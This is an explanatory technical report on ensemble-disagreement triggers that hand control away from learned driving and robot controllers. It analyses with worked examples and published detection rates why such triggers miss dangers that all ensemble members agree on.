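# Ensemble disagreement as a safety trigger: when harm rises while uncertainty stays low

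## What is an ensemble disagreement trigger?

An ensemble disagreement trigger is a rule that takes control away from a machine-learning system when the predictions of several models trained for the same task differ too much. The models together form the ensemble, and each model is a member. Engineers add these triggers to learned controllers, which are systems that choose actions from observations using a rule fitted to data, such as a neural network that steers a car or moves a robot arm. The fallback is what happens after the trigger fires. The machine may stop, or a simpler controller or a human may take over.

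The method relies on two inferences. Models trained on the same data should give similar answers wherever the data determine the answer, so wide disagreement suggests that the data did not cover the input. Engineers then treat an uncovered input as dangerous, but this second inference is much less secure than the first.

### One control step

Suppose a driving policy has five members, and from the same camera image they compute steering angles of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees. The software averages the angles to get 10 degrees and computes a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 0.4. It then compares the variance with a threshold, say 4. Because the variance is below the threshold, the car steers at 10 degrees.

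A moment later the members return 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 degrees. The average is still 10, so a controller that used only the average would carry on as before. But the variance is now 32, so the trigger fires and the fallback starts.

Ensemble members can also predict the next state of the world instead of an action. They are then part of a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of a sequence of actions. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), five prediction heads each output a mean for a robot's next state, and the variance across the five means is the score. When the score passes a fixed threshold, the model stops predicting further ahead. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) calls ensemble disagreement "the standard epistemic signal for learned dynamics", though in its tests the signal was informative only near the training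 data.

The choice of fallback depends on how much time there is. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, point out that a human can examine a doubtful case only when the process is slow enough. When the process runs in milliseconds, the fallback has to be automatic, such as the dead man's switch on a train, which stops operation in a reasonable manner.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, two measures

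A disagreement score is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that remains however much data one collects. A controller that has never met a certain road sign has a lot of epistemic uncertainty, which more pictures of the sign would reduce. Whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out or wait is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, because the choice could not be predicted even with a million more clips of similar pedestrians. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction.

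The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty can move. A better camera might show which way the pedestrian is leaning, and some of the "irreducible" randomness would disappear. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues more generally that reducibility depends on what one counts as knowledge.

For numerical predictions the usual measure is variance. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the total as follows (their models are draws from a Bayesian neural network, which play the part of members):

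$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance of the members' means} + \text{average of the members' variances}$$

The variance of the means is the epistemic part, and the average variance is the aleatoric part. Suppose the members with angles of 9 to 11 degrees each predict a variance of 25, because human drivers in the training data steered quite differently at such a bend. The total variance is 25.4, but only 0.4 of it is disagreement, so a trigger on the epistemic part does not fire.

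For predictions over categories, the usual measure is mutual information. It uses entropy, written $H$, which is 0 bits when one outcome has all the probability and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. With $M$ members and $p_m$ for the probabilities from member $m$, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the ensemble version:

$$\text{mutual information} \approx H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

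In words, it is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members. Four members that estimate the probability of a clear road might produce these values:

| Members' probabilities of "clear" | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
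| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

An average of 0.5 can come from members that all output 0.5 or from members whose outputs are split between high and low values. The disagreement score is zero in the first case and above zero in the second. It is also zero when four members all output 0.99, whether or not the road is clear.

Variance and mutual information usually move together when each member predicts something close to a bell curve of roughly constant width, according to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024). Otherwise they can diverge. For example, one member might predict that the car ahead will turn left or right with equal probability, while another predicts that it will certainly go straight on. If left is coded as −1, straight on as 0 and right as +1, both means are 0, so the variance of the means is 0, but the mutual information is 1 bit. *A Mutual Information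 Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends mutual information for this reason when several distinct outcomes are possible.

Mutual information has critics too. It peaks when ensemble members contradict each other with full confidence, which is not the same as plain ignorance. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) illustrate this in *Trust Me, I Know the Way* with a coin of unknown bias. If every degree of bias is equally plausible, mutual information is about 0.28 bits. It reaches 1 bit only if the coin is certain to land the same way every time and nobody can tell which way. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) also cites results in which estimators of epistemic uncertainty fell to near-random performance once the task was itself appreciably random.

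### Why members should diverge where data are scarce

The present form of the method comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) at DeepMind. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, they proposed training several networks with the same architecture on the same data, each with different random initial weights and a different random order of examples. They recommended five networks as a default.

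Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit the examples, and a large network can do this in many ways. Where examples are dense, all of these solutions must produce nearly the same outputs. Between and beyond the examples, the outputs can differ, depending on each network's starting weights and the path its training took. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, an older technique called bagging. This made results worse, probably because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

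Lakshminarayanan and colleagues checked whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs by training networks on handwritten digits and testing them on letters. As they added networks to the ensemble, the entropy of the averaged prediction stayed low on digits and rose on letters. That entropy mixes both kinds of uncertainty, so they also defined disagreement separately, as the sum of each member's divergence from the average prediction. Dividing this sum by the number of members gives the mutual information above. Among the letters, agreement was highest on "I", which looks like the digit 1, even though the networks had never trained on letters.

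The same work contains the basic idea behind the trigger, which is to trust the prediction when confidence is above a threshold and otherwise turn to a human or a simpler model.

In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) compared the variation from the random seed with the variation from resampling the training data. Across four image and text classification tasks, the resampling variation was on average only 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the seed variation. Ordinary deep ensembles recovered most of the seed variation, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. These results are good support for training ensemble members from different random starts alone, but Jain and Bates note that their theorems hold for large samples and assume that the model can express the true relationship. If it cannot, members can converge on the same wrong function.

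Scarce data does not fully explain epistemic uncertainty either. In a simple curve-fitting task, Depeweg and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty was highest where examples were fewest. But in a simulated task with an abrupt reset at one edge, it peaked near that edge, where the dynamics were hard to learn, even though another corner had fewer examples.

### An early control rule: EnsembleDAgger

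Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, applied the idea to control. They worked on imitation learning, in which a novice network learns to copy an expert. An earlier algorithm, DAgger, lets the novice and expert share control during training, records the action the expert would choose in every state they visit, and retrains the novice on the growing dataset. The novice learns more this way than from watching the expert, but it can also steer the system into failure.

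EnsembleDAgger makes the novice an ensemble and lets it act only if two conditions hold:

- the variance of the members' actions is at most a threshold χ (the "doubt rule");
- the squared distance between the members' average action and the expert's action is at most a threshold τ (the "discrepancy rule").

Otherwise the expert acts. Researchers still use the rule as a baseline, for instance in *CubeDAgger* (2025), which states it with the standard deviation instead of the variance. A deployed controller normally has no expert action to compare with its own, so the doubt rule is the only one of the two conditions that carries over directly.

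The case for the doubt rule depends on Menda and colleagues' explicit assumption that experts rarely go near failure. States unlike those in the expert's demonstrations are therefore likely to be closer to failure. Variance grows with unfamiliarity, so it can serve as a proxy for how close a state is to failure.

This worked well in their tests. On a simulated inverted pendulum, with ten networks, the doubt rule let the novice act near demonstrated states. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered, often dangerous regions where novice and expert matched by chance. With fixed thresholds and 30 repetitions of six training rounds, the doubt rule produced no failures, defined as leaving the region from which the expert could still recover, while both settings of the discrepancy rule produced some. On a simulated running robot, with five networks, the doubt rule again gave the better trade-off,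 although that environment has no strict notion of safety, so they used the score instead.

These results show what disagreement can do where the assumption holds, but they do not test the assumption itself. Menda and colleagues say that the domain satisfies it. They list the "conflation of safety and familiarity" as future work and name the obvious exception, "bottleneck" states, where the expert must often pass close to danger to reach the goal.

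*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses that exception. Bringing a fork close to a person's mouth is a bottleneck in the paper's sense. The robot may have seen the movement many times, so the ensemble variance is low, but a small error matters a great deal. The method therefore scores novelty by ensemble variance and risk by a learned estimate of the chance of task failure. It calls the human when either score crosses its threshold.

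### Expected harm and the four combinations

To judge when a silent trigger is a problem, we need a measure of danger that does not depend on the ensemble. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) takes one from decision theory. Every outcome has a cost, and an unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost exceeds a severity threshold. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. The paper defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty.

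Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome times its severity, summed over all harmful outcomes. Suppose a manoeuvre carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision with severity 5,000 and a 1-in-10 chance of a scuffed bumper with severity 2. If only outcomes with a severity of at least 10 count as harmful, the scuff is excluded and the expected harm is 5. At a lower speed, the same collision might have severity 500, and the expected harm would fall to 0.5.

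Nothing in that change of speed need alter the members' steering angles. The disagreement score contains no term for severity, and it contains the probability of harm only indirectly, in so far as unfamiliar inputs lead to bad outcomes. Varshney's definition has two parts, and the score addresses one of them. Disagreement and expected harm can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Low expected harm | High expected harm |
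|---|---|---|
| **Low disagreement** | The controller acts, rightly: a familiar, empty road. | **The controller acts and the trigger stays silent: a familiar bottleneck, or an error that all members share.** |
| **High disagreement** | The trigger fires needlessly: a robot arm in an unfamiliar pose, with nothing nearby to hit. | The trigger fires as intended: an unfamiliar state close to failure. |

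A needless alarm wastes time and a supervisor's attention. This report is about the combination in bold, low disagreement with high expected harm, where no alarm comes at all. For example, suppose the five members from the control step above propose 9 to 11 degrees, with a variance of 0.4, on a straight road beside a wall. The variance is the same as on a bend where 10 degrees is correct, so the trigger doesn't fire and the car turns towards the wall.

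## Why can expected harm rise while the members agree?

An emergency stop is a convenient way to see how disagreement and expected harm come apart, because the physics fits into one formula:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

Here $d$ is the stopping distance once the brakes are on, $v$ is the speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, which measures how well the tyres grip the road.

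Suppose an obstacle stands 20 m ahead. Each of five members estimates $\mu$ from the camera image, and the software converts each estimate into a stopping distance. The estimates have a mean of 0.80, which is typical of dry asphalt, and a standard deviation of 0.01. The trigger fires when the standard deviation of the five predicted distances exceeds 1 m.

### Agreed danger

At 25 m/s (90 km/h), all the members predict a stopping distance of about 39.8 m. A difference of 0.01 in friction changes this by only 0.5 m, so the trigger does not fire. Yet all the predictions correctly imply a crash, because the car is still travelling at 17.6 m/s after 20 m of full braking.

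The spread is partly related to the danger, since it grows with the square of the speed, as the stopping distance does. It is always one eightieth of the stopping distance, so it passes the 1 m threshold at about 35 m/s. But above 17.7 m/s the car cannot stop within 20 m. Between those two speeds, braking cannot prevent the crash, and the trigger does not fire. An engineer could lower the threshold to 0.25 m so that the trigger fires at the right speed for an obstacle 20 m away. That threshold would be wrong for an obstacle at 10 m or 40 m, because the score does not include the distance to the obstacle.

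Members can also agree that a danger is possible but not certain. If all five predict a 30% chance that a pedestrian will step into the road, their disagreement is zero, but the chance is still 30%.

### The same prediction with more at stake

Now suppose the obstacle is a traffic cone, the car is travelling at 15 m/s, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it fails to stop in time. The cone has a severity of 2, and under the earlier rule only outcomes with a severity of at least 10 count as harmful, so the expected harm is zero. If a pedestrian with a severity of 5,000 stands in the cone's place, the expected harm is 5. Speed, friction and distance stay the same, so the five stopping distances do too.

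Varshney traces this gap to how engineers train models. A standard loss function depends only on the predicted value and the true value. The harm an error does to people can also depend on the input, so the same error, such as overestimating the grip by a tenth, may destroy a cone in one case and kill someone in the other.

Training the members to predict harm directly would solve only part of the problem. Their average prediction would jump when the pedestrian appeared, and a planner could act on that average. But if all five members predicted a harm of 5, their spread would be zero, the same as if they all predicted no harm, so a trigger based on spread would still not fire.

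### A hidden cause

At 15 m/s the members predict a stopping distance of 14.3 m, with a spread of about 0.2 m. That leaves almost 6 m to spare. But suppose a thin film on the road, invisible to the camera, has cut the friction to 0.4. The true stopping distance is then 28.7 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 8.2 m/s (30 km/h).

More members would not have helped. After training, each member is a fixed function of its input. The film does not change the image, so it cannot change any of the five outputs, or any score that the software computes from them. If $x$ is the input and $z$ is the hidden condition of the road, then

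$$\text{expected harm at } x = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, h(x, z)$$

where $h(x,z)$ is the expected harm when the road is in condition $z$. The disagreement score is a function of $x$ alone. Suppose a change in the weather raises the share of filmed roads from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, while the images look the same. The expected harm from films rises a thousandfold, and the score stays exactly where it was.

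Training data that include such films would make the forecasts better calibrated without making the members disagree. If 5% of the training stops had taken place on an invisible film, all five members could learn to predict the same average distance of 15.1 m with a standard deviation of 3.1 m. In the variance formula from the previous section, the film would then raise the average of the members' variances, which the disagreement score leaves out. A trigger on total variance would include that average, but would give the same value on every dry road that looks like this one.

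*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) gives a related example from driving. Haklidir trained a car on a simulated highway, giving it the positions and speeds of the four nearest vehicles. At each step the simulator hid each vehicle at random, with a probability of 10%, 25% or 50%. Five networks learned to predict the next observation. A hidden vehicle appeared as zeros both in the networks' input and in the values they had to predict, so they could match those values without any information about the vehicle. Their predictions soon agreed, even when half the vehicles were hidden. Haklidir calls this "observability blindness".

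In that study, the disagreement score set how closely the learning car followed a teacher that could see every vehicle. It did not control a handover. With 50% of vehicles hidden, the teacher's influence stayed noticeably above its minimum for only about 2,800 of 50,000 training steps in the run that Haklidir measured. Collision rates rose with the share of hidden vehicles, from 17.8% to 20.9% to 26.7%, but these figures come from a comparison system with a fixed level of guidance. The study therefore demonstrates the mechanism well but gives no miss rate for a trigger. The hiding was also milder than a real blind corner, because the simulator randomly chose which vehicles to hide at every step, so a missing car usually reappeared soon.

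Haklidir proposes, without having tested it, that the networks should predict the full state, including vehicles the car cannot see. This would make those vehicles part of the task, but it might not restore the disagreement, because networks that minimise squared error on plenty of data would tend to converge on the same average position for an unseen vehicle. Each network would also have to predict how far the vehicle might be from that average.

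The outcome of an action can reveal a hidden cause that the input did not. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (Banerjee and Goan, 2026) uses the running example of a wheeled robot with a loose wheel. The robot drifts, and its controller cannot distinguish an error in its estimated position from a mechanical fault. Banerjee and Goan also use five predictive networks, but they compare each prediction with what the sensors record next. They freeze the networks beforehand, because with continued training the networks would learn the faulty dynamics and the error would disappear. Their published warning score also includes terms for masked sensors and delayed actions, so its rise in their walking-robot tests does not isolate the effect of prediction error.

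The car on the film gets this information late. Full braking slows it at 3.9 m/s² instead of the expected 7.8, and it can measure this within a fraction of a second. By then it is less than 20 m from the obstacle and needs 28.7 m to stop. A light brake test further back would have been more useful, and would be similar to the actions Banerjee and Goan recommend for finding out what has changed.

### A shared error

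Suppose instead that the film is visible as a slight sheen in the camera image, but no member's friction estimate depends on the sheen, perhaps because none of the training roads had one. The members again predict 14.3 m, the trigger does not fire, and the car crashes at the same speed.

Unlike in the case of the invisible film, a better model could have prevented this crash using the same image. Disagreement is supposed to reveal this kind of missing knowledge, but nothing in training forces the members to diverge where data are scarce. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about networks that stand in for engineering simulations. It notes that an ensemble's score is calculated without comparing the input to the training inputs, and that members with highly correlated solutions produce a narrow spread even when their common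 prediction is wrong. In the paper's tests on car aerodynamics, the ensemble still generally assigned more uncertainty to the places with larger errors, but engineers have to check this relationship for each application.

The members can agree even when the data contain no answer. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, imagines a world with two kinds of input. All the training examples are of the first kind, and their labels are fair coin flips. For inputs of the second kind, the label always equals a hidden bit that the coin flips do not reveal. The uncertainty about that label is therefore one bit however many training examples there are, although a single example of the second kind would remove it.

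Young proves that disagreement can fall to zero in such a world. If training brings every member to the best prediction the data allow, they all give the unknown label a probability of 0.5. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's score fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed constant. This result applies most directly to models trained across many datasets or tasks. Young derives a different formula for networks that fit a single fixed dataset exactly, which is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble. There, the spread at an unfamiliar input is left over from the random starting weights, and its size depends on a setting the engineer chose before training. The spread can be too large or too small, and the formula does not include the true uncertainty.

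In the car example, millions of stops on dry roads would not show whether the car grips on a road with a sheen, but one test stop on such a road could. If every member predicted a 50% chance of grip, total uncertainty would be high. Members that ignore the sheen are worse because they produce a low total uncertainty.

Members can also keep agreeing after the conditions that justified their agreement have changed. Mesto and Cruz (2026), in *The Consensus Paradox*, had four expert teachers guide a learner through a grid world whose goals changed over time. The ensemble methods with the highest agreement among teachers had a success rate of 32.3%, compared with 34.5% for picking a teacher at random. The gap is small, and the experiment involved no safety trigger, but high agreement did not indicate good advice in this setting.

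### What disagreement leaves out of the error

A short piece of algebra explains why a shared error leaves the score low. Let $y$ be the true value, $f_1, \dots, f_M$ the members' predictions and $\bar f$ their average. Each member's error splits into two pieces:

$$f_i - y = (f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$$

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is $2(\bar f - y)$ times the average of $f_i - \bar f$, and that average is zero by the definition of $\bar f$. What remains is

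$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-y)^2}_{\text{average squared member error}} = \underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{squared error of the ensemble mean}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-\bar f)^2}_{\text{variance among members}}$$

The true value $y$ does not appear in the last term. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits this result, the ambiguity decomposition, to Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), who used it to explain why averaging models improves accuracy. For a controller that acts on the average prediction, the squared error of the mean is what matters, but the disagreement score measures only the last term.

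The variance among the members is about 0.03 m² on both the filmed road and a dry road. Their mean prediction is 14.3 m too short on the filmed road, a squared error of about 205 m², but its error is close to zero on the dry road.

The identity also holds for weighted averages, as *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves, but in this form it applies only to squared error. It is the split of error into bias and variance under another name. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives it from that split by averaging over a finite set of trained models instead of over all possible training sets. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) uses the two-member case to prove that separately trained models will agree, and the proof does not require them to be accurate. If both models have a high error, the average of their predictions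 may too, and the difference between those errors, which is the disagreement, can still be tiny.

Ensembles that predict probabilities have the same limitation. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) divide the avoidable part of a language model's prediction loss into a "visible" part, which pooling the members removes, and an "invisible" part, which remains and includes the members' shared errors. They point out that mutual information, the usual score for categories, also omits shared epistemic uncertainty, because that uncertainty is included in the members' average entropy, which the formula subtracts.

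### How correlation changes the score

Real members are neither fully independent nor identical, so it helps to know what happens in between. Suppose that each member's error has an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$, and that any two members' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of an average of $M$ such errors is

$$E\big[(\bar f-y)^2\big] = \frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

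The average squared member error is $\sigma^2$, and the decomposition says that disagreement makes up the difference:

$$E[\text{disagreement}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

*AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026), which applies ensemble theory to the automatic design of networks, gives both expressions in an equivalent form. For five members with $\sigma = 1$, the values are:

| Correlation of errors | Expected disagreement | Expected squared error of the mean | Error divided by disagreement |
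|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | undefined |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the disagreement falls to a tenth while the ensemble's expected squared error becomes 4.6 times as large. The accuracy of the individual members stays the same, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would not detect the change. Adding members hardly reduces the error. With a correlation of 0.9, an ensemble of 100 still has an expected squared error of 0.90.

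The formula assumes that errors average to zero. A constant bias shared by all members, such as the missing 14.3 m on the filmed road, adds its square to the expected squared error of the ensemble mean but does not change how much the members disagree.

The last column of the table also shows when disagreement works. If the correlation is the same for all inputs, an input with twice the error variance has twice the disagreement and twice the squared error. Disagreement therefore ranks inputs correctly, even when the members are highly correlated. But its scale is wrong, which matters for a trigger with a fixed threshold. An engineer who assumed independent errors when the correlation was 0.9 would underestimate the squared error by a factor of 46.

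Several experiments have found errors of scale. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a robot's world model whose ensemble members share part of one network. Replacing them with independently trained members roughly halved the overconfidence in predictions 100 steps ahead, but the new ensemble was still overconfident by a factor of 5.2, and its 68% intervals contained only 15% of the outcomes. The independent members differed in both starting weights and the order of training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shared network.

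In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) trained ensembles of ten networks to predict the energies of molecules, then tested them on configurations with higher energies than any in training. The uncertainty scores ranked the errors better than they did on familiar configurations, but matched the size of the errors less well. The calibration error, which measures this mismatch in size, rose about fourfold for one training method and sevenfold for the other. The measure included the members' own predicted variances as well as their disagreement, so correlation alone does not explain the increase.

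If the correlation differs between inputs, the ranking can fail too. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* reports a rank correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and prediction error when the actions resembled those of the trained policy, but 0.027, practically no relationship, when the actions were random. Disagreement therefore gave almost no guidance in unfamiliar situations, where a trigger is most useful.

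Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report a more encouraging trend for language models. As models grow, the members' spread shrinks, but the invisible portion of the loss shrinks faster. For one family of models, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the spread by about 31% and the invisible portion by about 42%. Disagreement would then capture a growing share of the avoidable error, although the slope depends on an uncertain estimate of how much loss is unavoidable. It is not yet known whether learned controllers follow the same pattern. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried rewarding members for differing from one another, which increased the spread, but mostly by making the individual members less accurate.

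### Was the trigger ever meant to measure risk?

A defender of these triggers can answer much of this criticism by saying that disagreement triggers are meant to detect unreliable predictions, and that another component should assess whether a reliable prediction is dangerous. Varshney's two-part definition of safety supports this division.

The reply is convincing when the members agree that there is danger. A simple speed rule could compare the predicted stopping distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle and keep the car below 17.7 m/s when the obstacle is 20 m away. The car would never reach the obstacle at 25 m/s, and the rule would not depend on the members disagreeing. The reply also covers the cone and the pedestrian if some component recognises the pedestrian and requires a larger margin. ThriftyDAgger divides the work this way, scoring novelty and risk separately.

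Safety filters are a standard component in robotics for handling known danger. They override actions that would lead to an unsafe state. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025), such filters can withstand worst-case disturbances, but when they rely on a learned world model, the model's epistemic uncertainty can make them unreliable. A disagreement trigger naturally complements a filter that blocks actions the model predicts to be unsafe, because the trigger blocks actions for which the members' predictions diverge.

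This arrangement does not help on the film-covered road. The speed rule uses the same predicted distance of 14.3 m, which is less than 20 m, so it lets the car continue. The rule and the trigger both fail, whether the film is invisible or ignored. To handle known danger, the other component needs a source of information that does not share the members' error, such as a friction sensor or a brake test.

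Otherwise, it needs a margin that does not depend on the prediction. If engineers assumed a friction coefficient of 0.4 on every road, the car could travel at no more than 12.5 m/s with an obstacle 20 m ahead, and it would stop in time on the film. But it would also be limited to 12.5 m/s on dry roads, where 17.7 m/s would be safe.

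## How often have disagreement triggers caught failures?

The film on the road shows that a trigger can miss a failure, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers run a controller many times, note which runs fail, and check whether the disagreement score crossed its threshold in each run. The detection rate is the share of failed runs with an alarm, so it is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs with an alarm. Both rates are needed to judge a trigger, because one that always fires detects every failure and one that never fires raises no false alarms.

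The most informative tests are closed-loop, meaning each action changes the controller's next input. A small steering error leads to a slightly unusual view, which can lead to a larger error, and a fixed set of test images can't show this build-up.

### Lava in a platform game

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained game-playing agents on a few levels and tested them on new ones. Their first game was a 25-cell grid with one goal and one cell of lava. Averaging nine networks significantly reduced the share of new grids in which the agent stepped into the lava.

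They then tested CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin, and removed every obstacle except lava. Falling into the lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time was an acceptable failure. They trained five agents from different random starts. Neither averaging the five nor taking a majority vote significantly reduced catastrophes compared with a single agent. Kenton and colleagues suspect that delay explains the difference from the grid results. On the grid, the agent enters the lava one step after its mistake, whereas in CoinRun it jumps, cannot change course in mid-air, and lands in the lava a few steps later.

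So they tried the ensemble as an alarm instead. Each agent has a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. The alarm score was

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the five estimates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. On 1,000 new levels, agents with only ten training levels predicted a catastrophe in the next step better when the score included $\sigma$. The spread helped less when the agents had to predict ten steps ahead, and less again when they had trained on more levels. The signal was therefore weaker in the better-trained agents, which are the ones an engineer would deploy.

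Kenton and colleagues plotted results for all possible thresholds instead of choosing one, so their study gives no single detection rate. A one-step warning would also be of little use in this game, because the agent is already in the air by then.

### Opposite results for two robots

Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, trained five policies to copy demonstrations and raised an alarm when the variance of the proposed actions exceeded a fixed threshold. They tuned the threshold by hand to minimize errors, arriving at 2.5 for a navigation task and 0.0175 for a manipulation task.

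In the navigation task, a simulated vehicle drove at constant speed through a narrow passage to a goal that a person had chosen. The demonstrations covered only three goals. A run failed if the vehicle hit a wall or did not reach the goal. In the manipulation task, a simulated arm had to lift a mug or one of two bowls, and failed if its gripper closed on nothing or the object never reached the target height.

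The paper reports a "true positive rate" of 1.92% for the ensemble in navigation, but this is a share of all runs, not of failed runs. Another 19.80% of runs failed without an alarm, so the ensemble caught about 9% of failures (1.92 / 21.72). The table converts all the results the same way. The other two monitors use a learned value that predicts the outcome of the whole run.

| Monitor | Navigation: failures caught | Navigation: false alarms | Manipulation: failures caught | Manipulation: false alarms |
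|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of five policies | 9% | 16% | 84% | 49% |
| Value based on total reward | 14% | 8% | 18% | 12% |
| Value based on the closest approach to failure | 90% | 2% | 52% | 18% |

In navigation, the ensemble's alarms were misleading, since runs with an alarm failed less often (13%) than runs without one (23%). In manipulation, runs with an alarm failed more often (46% versus 13%), so alarms there did help predict failure. The comparison between monitors is only rough, because 22% of navigation runs failed in the ensemble's test and 42% failed in the tests of the other two.

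The navigation threshold, a variance of 2.5, was also very high. The vehicle's turning rate could range from −2 to 2. If the members' outputs stay within those limits, their variance can exceed 2.5 only when some members output sharp left turns and others output sharp right turns. The variance exceeded the threshold in 14% of runs, most of which succeeded.

The members can agree all the way to a crash because the variance covers only the next action, while the failure depends on a long series of actions. Suppose a robot has to drive through a doorway 30 m away, and all five members keep choosing a heading 2° too far to the left. After 30 m the robot is about 1 m off course and hits the frame, even though each action was nearly right. The members might start to disagree at the frame, but an alarm there would be too late for a vehicle that cannot brake.

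Disagreement can also cause false alarms before a grasp. Jeong and colleagues show a run in which the ensemble stopped the arm as it reached for an object it could have lifted safely. There are usually several good ways to approach a mug. If one member outputs an approach from the left and another outputs one from the right, the variance is high even though both would succeed.

Predicting the whole run is not enough to solve these problems. The value based on total reward also looks ahead, but it caught few failures in either task. In manipulation, the ensemble caught more failures than either of the other monitors, although it also interrupted about half of the successful runs.

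### Erratic failures and steady failures

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, divide failures into two types. In an erratic failure, the robot's plan keeps changing. The robot may switch between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right until it hits the obstacle. In a task progression failure, the robot acts consistently but does not solve the task. It may stall, drift away or place an object firmly in the wrong spot.

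Their monitor, Sentinel, has a separate detector for each type. The detector for erratic failures is related to ensemble disagreement but is not the same thing, because it follows a single policy over time. The policy might plan 16 steps, carry out the first 8 and then plan another 16. Both plans cover steps 9 to 16, so the software can compare them there. It samples many plans each time, because the policy is a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into actions and can produce several different valid plans from one input. The score adds up the differences over the run:

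$$\eta_t = \sum_i D(\text{plans}_i,\ \text{plans}_{i+1})$$

where $D$ is a statistical distance between two sets of plans on the steps they share. Five ensemble members that all change their plans together would have a high score here and low disagreement. Five members that stick to five different plans would have the reverse.

The second detector is a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about images. It receives a video of the run and a description of the task, and judges whether the robot is making progress.

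For the first detector, Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from successful runs, using 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one. A run failed if the robot did not complete its task. These are the results for two simulated robots closing a box, where most failures were erratic, and for a real robot pushing a chair:

| Detector | Box: failures caught | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures caught | Chair: false alarms |
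|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency over time | 99% | 6% | 80% | 10% |
| Vision-language model | 77% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 13% | 100% | 10% |

On the box task, adding the second detector caught one percentage point more of the failures but doubled the false alarms. It was far more useful in simulated tests where most failures were steady. The consistency score alone caught 44% of those, while the two detectors together caught 93% and raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. An engineer who does not know which type of failure to expect has good reason to use both.

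The chair results come from only ten failures and ten successes. A monitor that catches 75% of failures would catch all ten about 6% of the time, so the 100% detection rate is weak evidence that the monitor is perfect.

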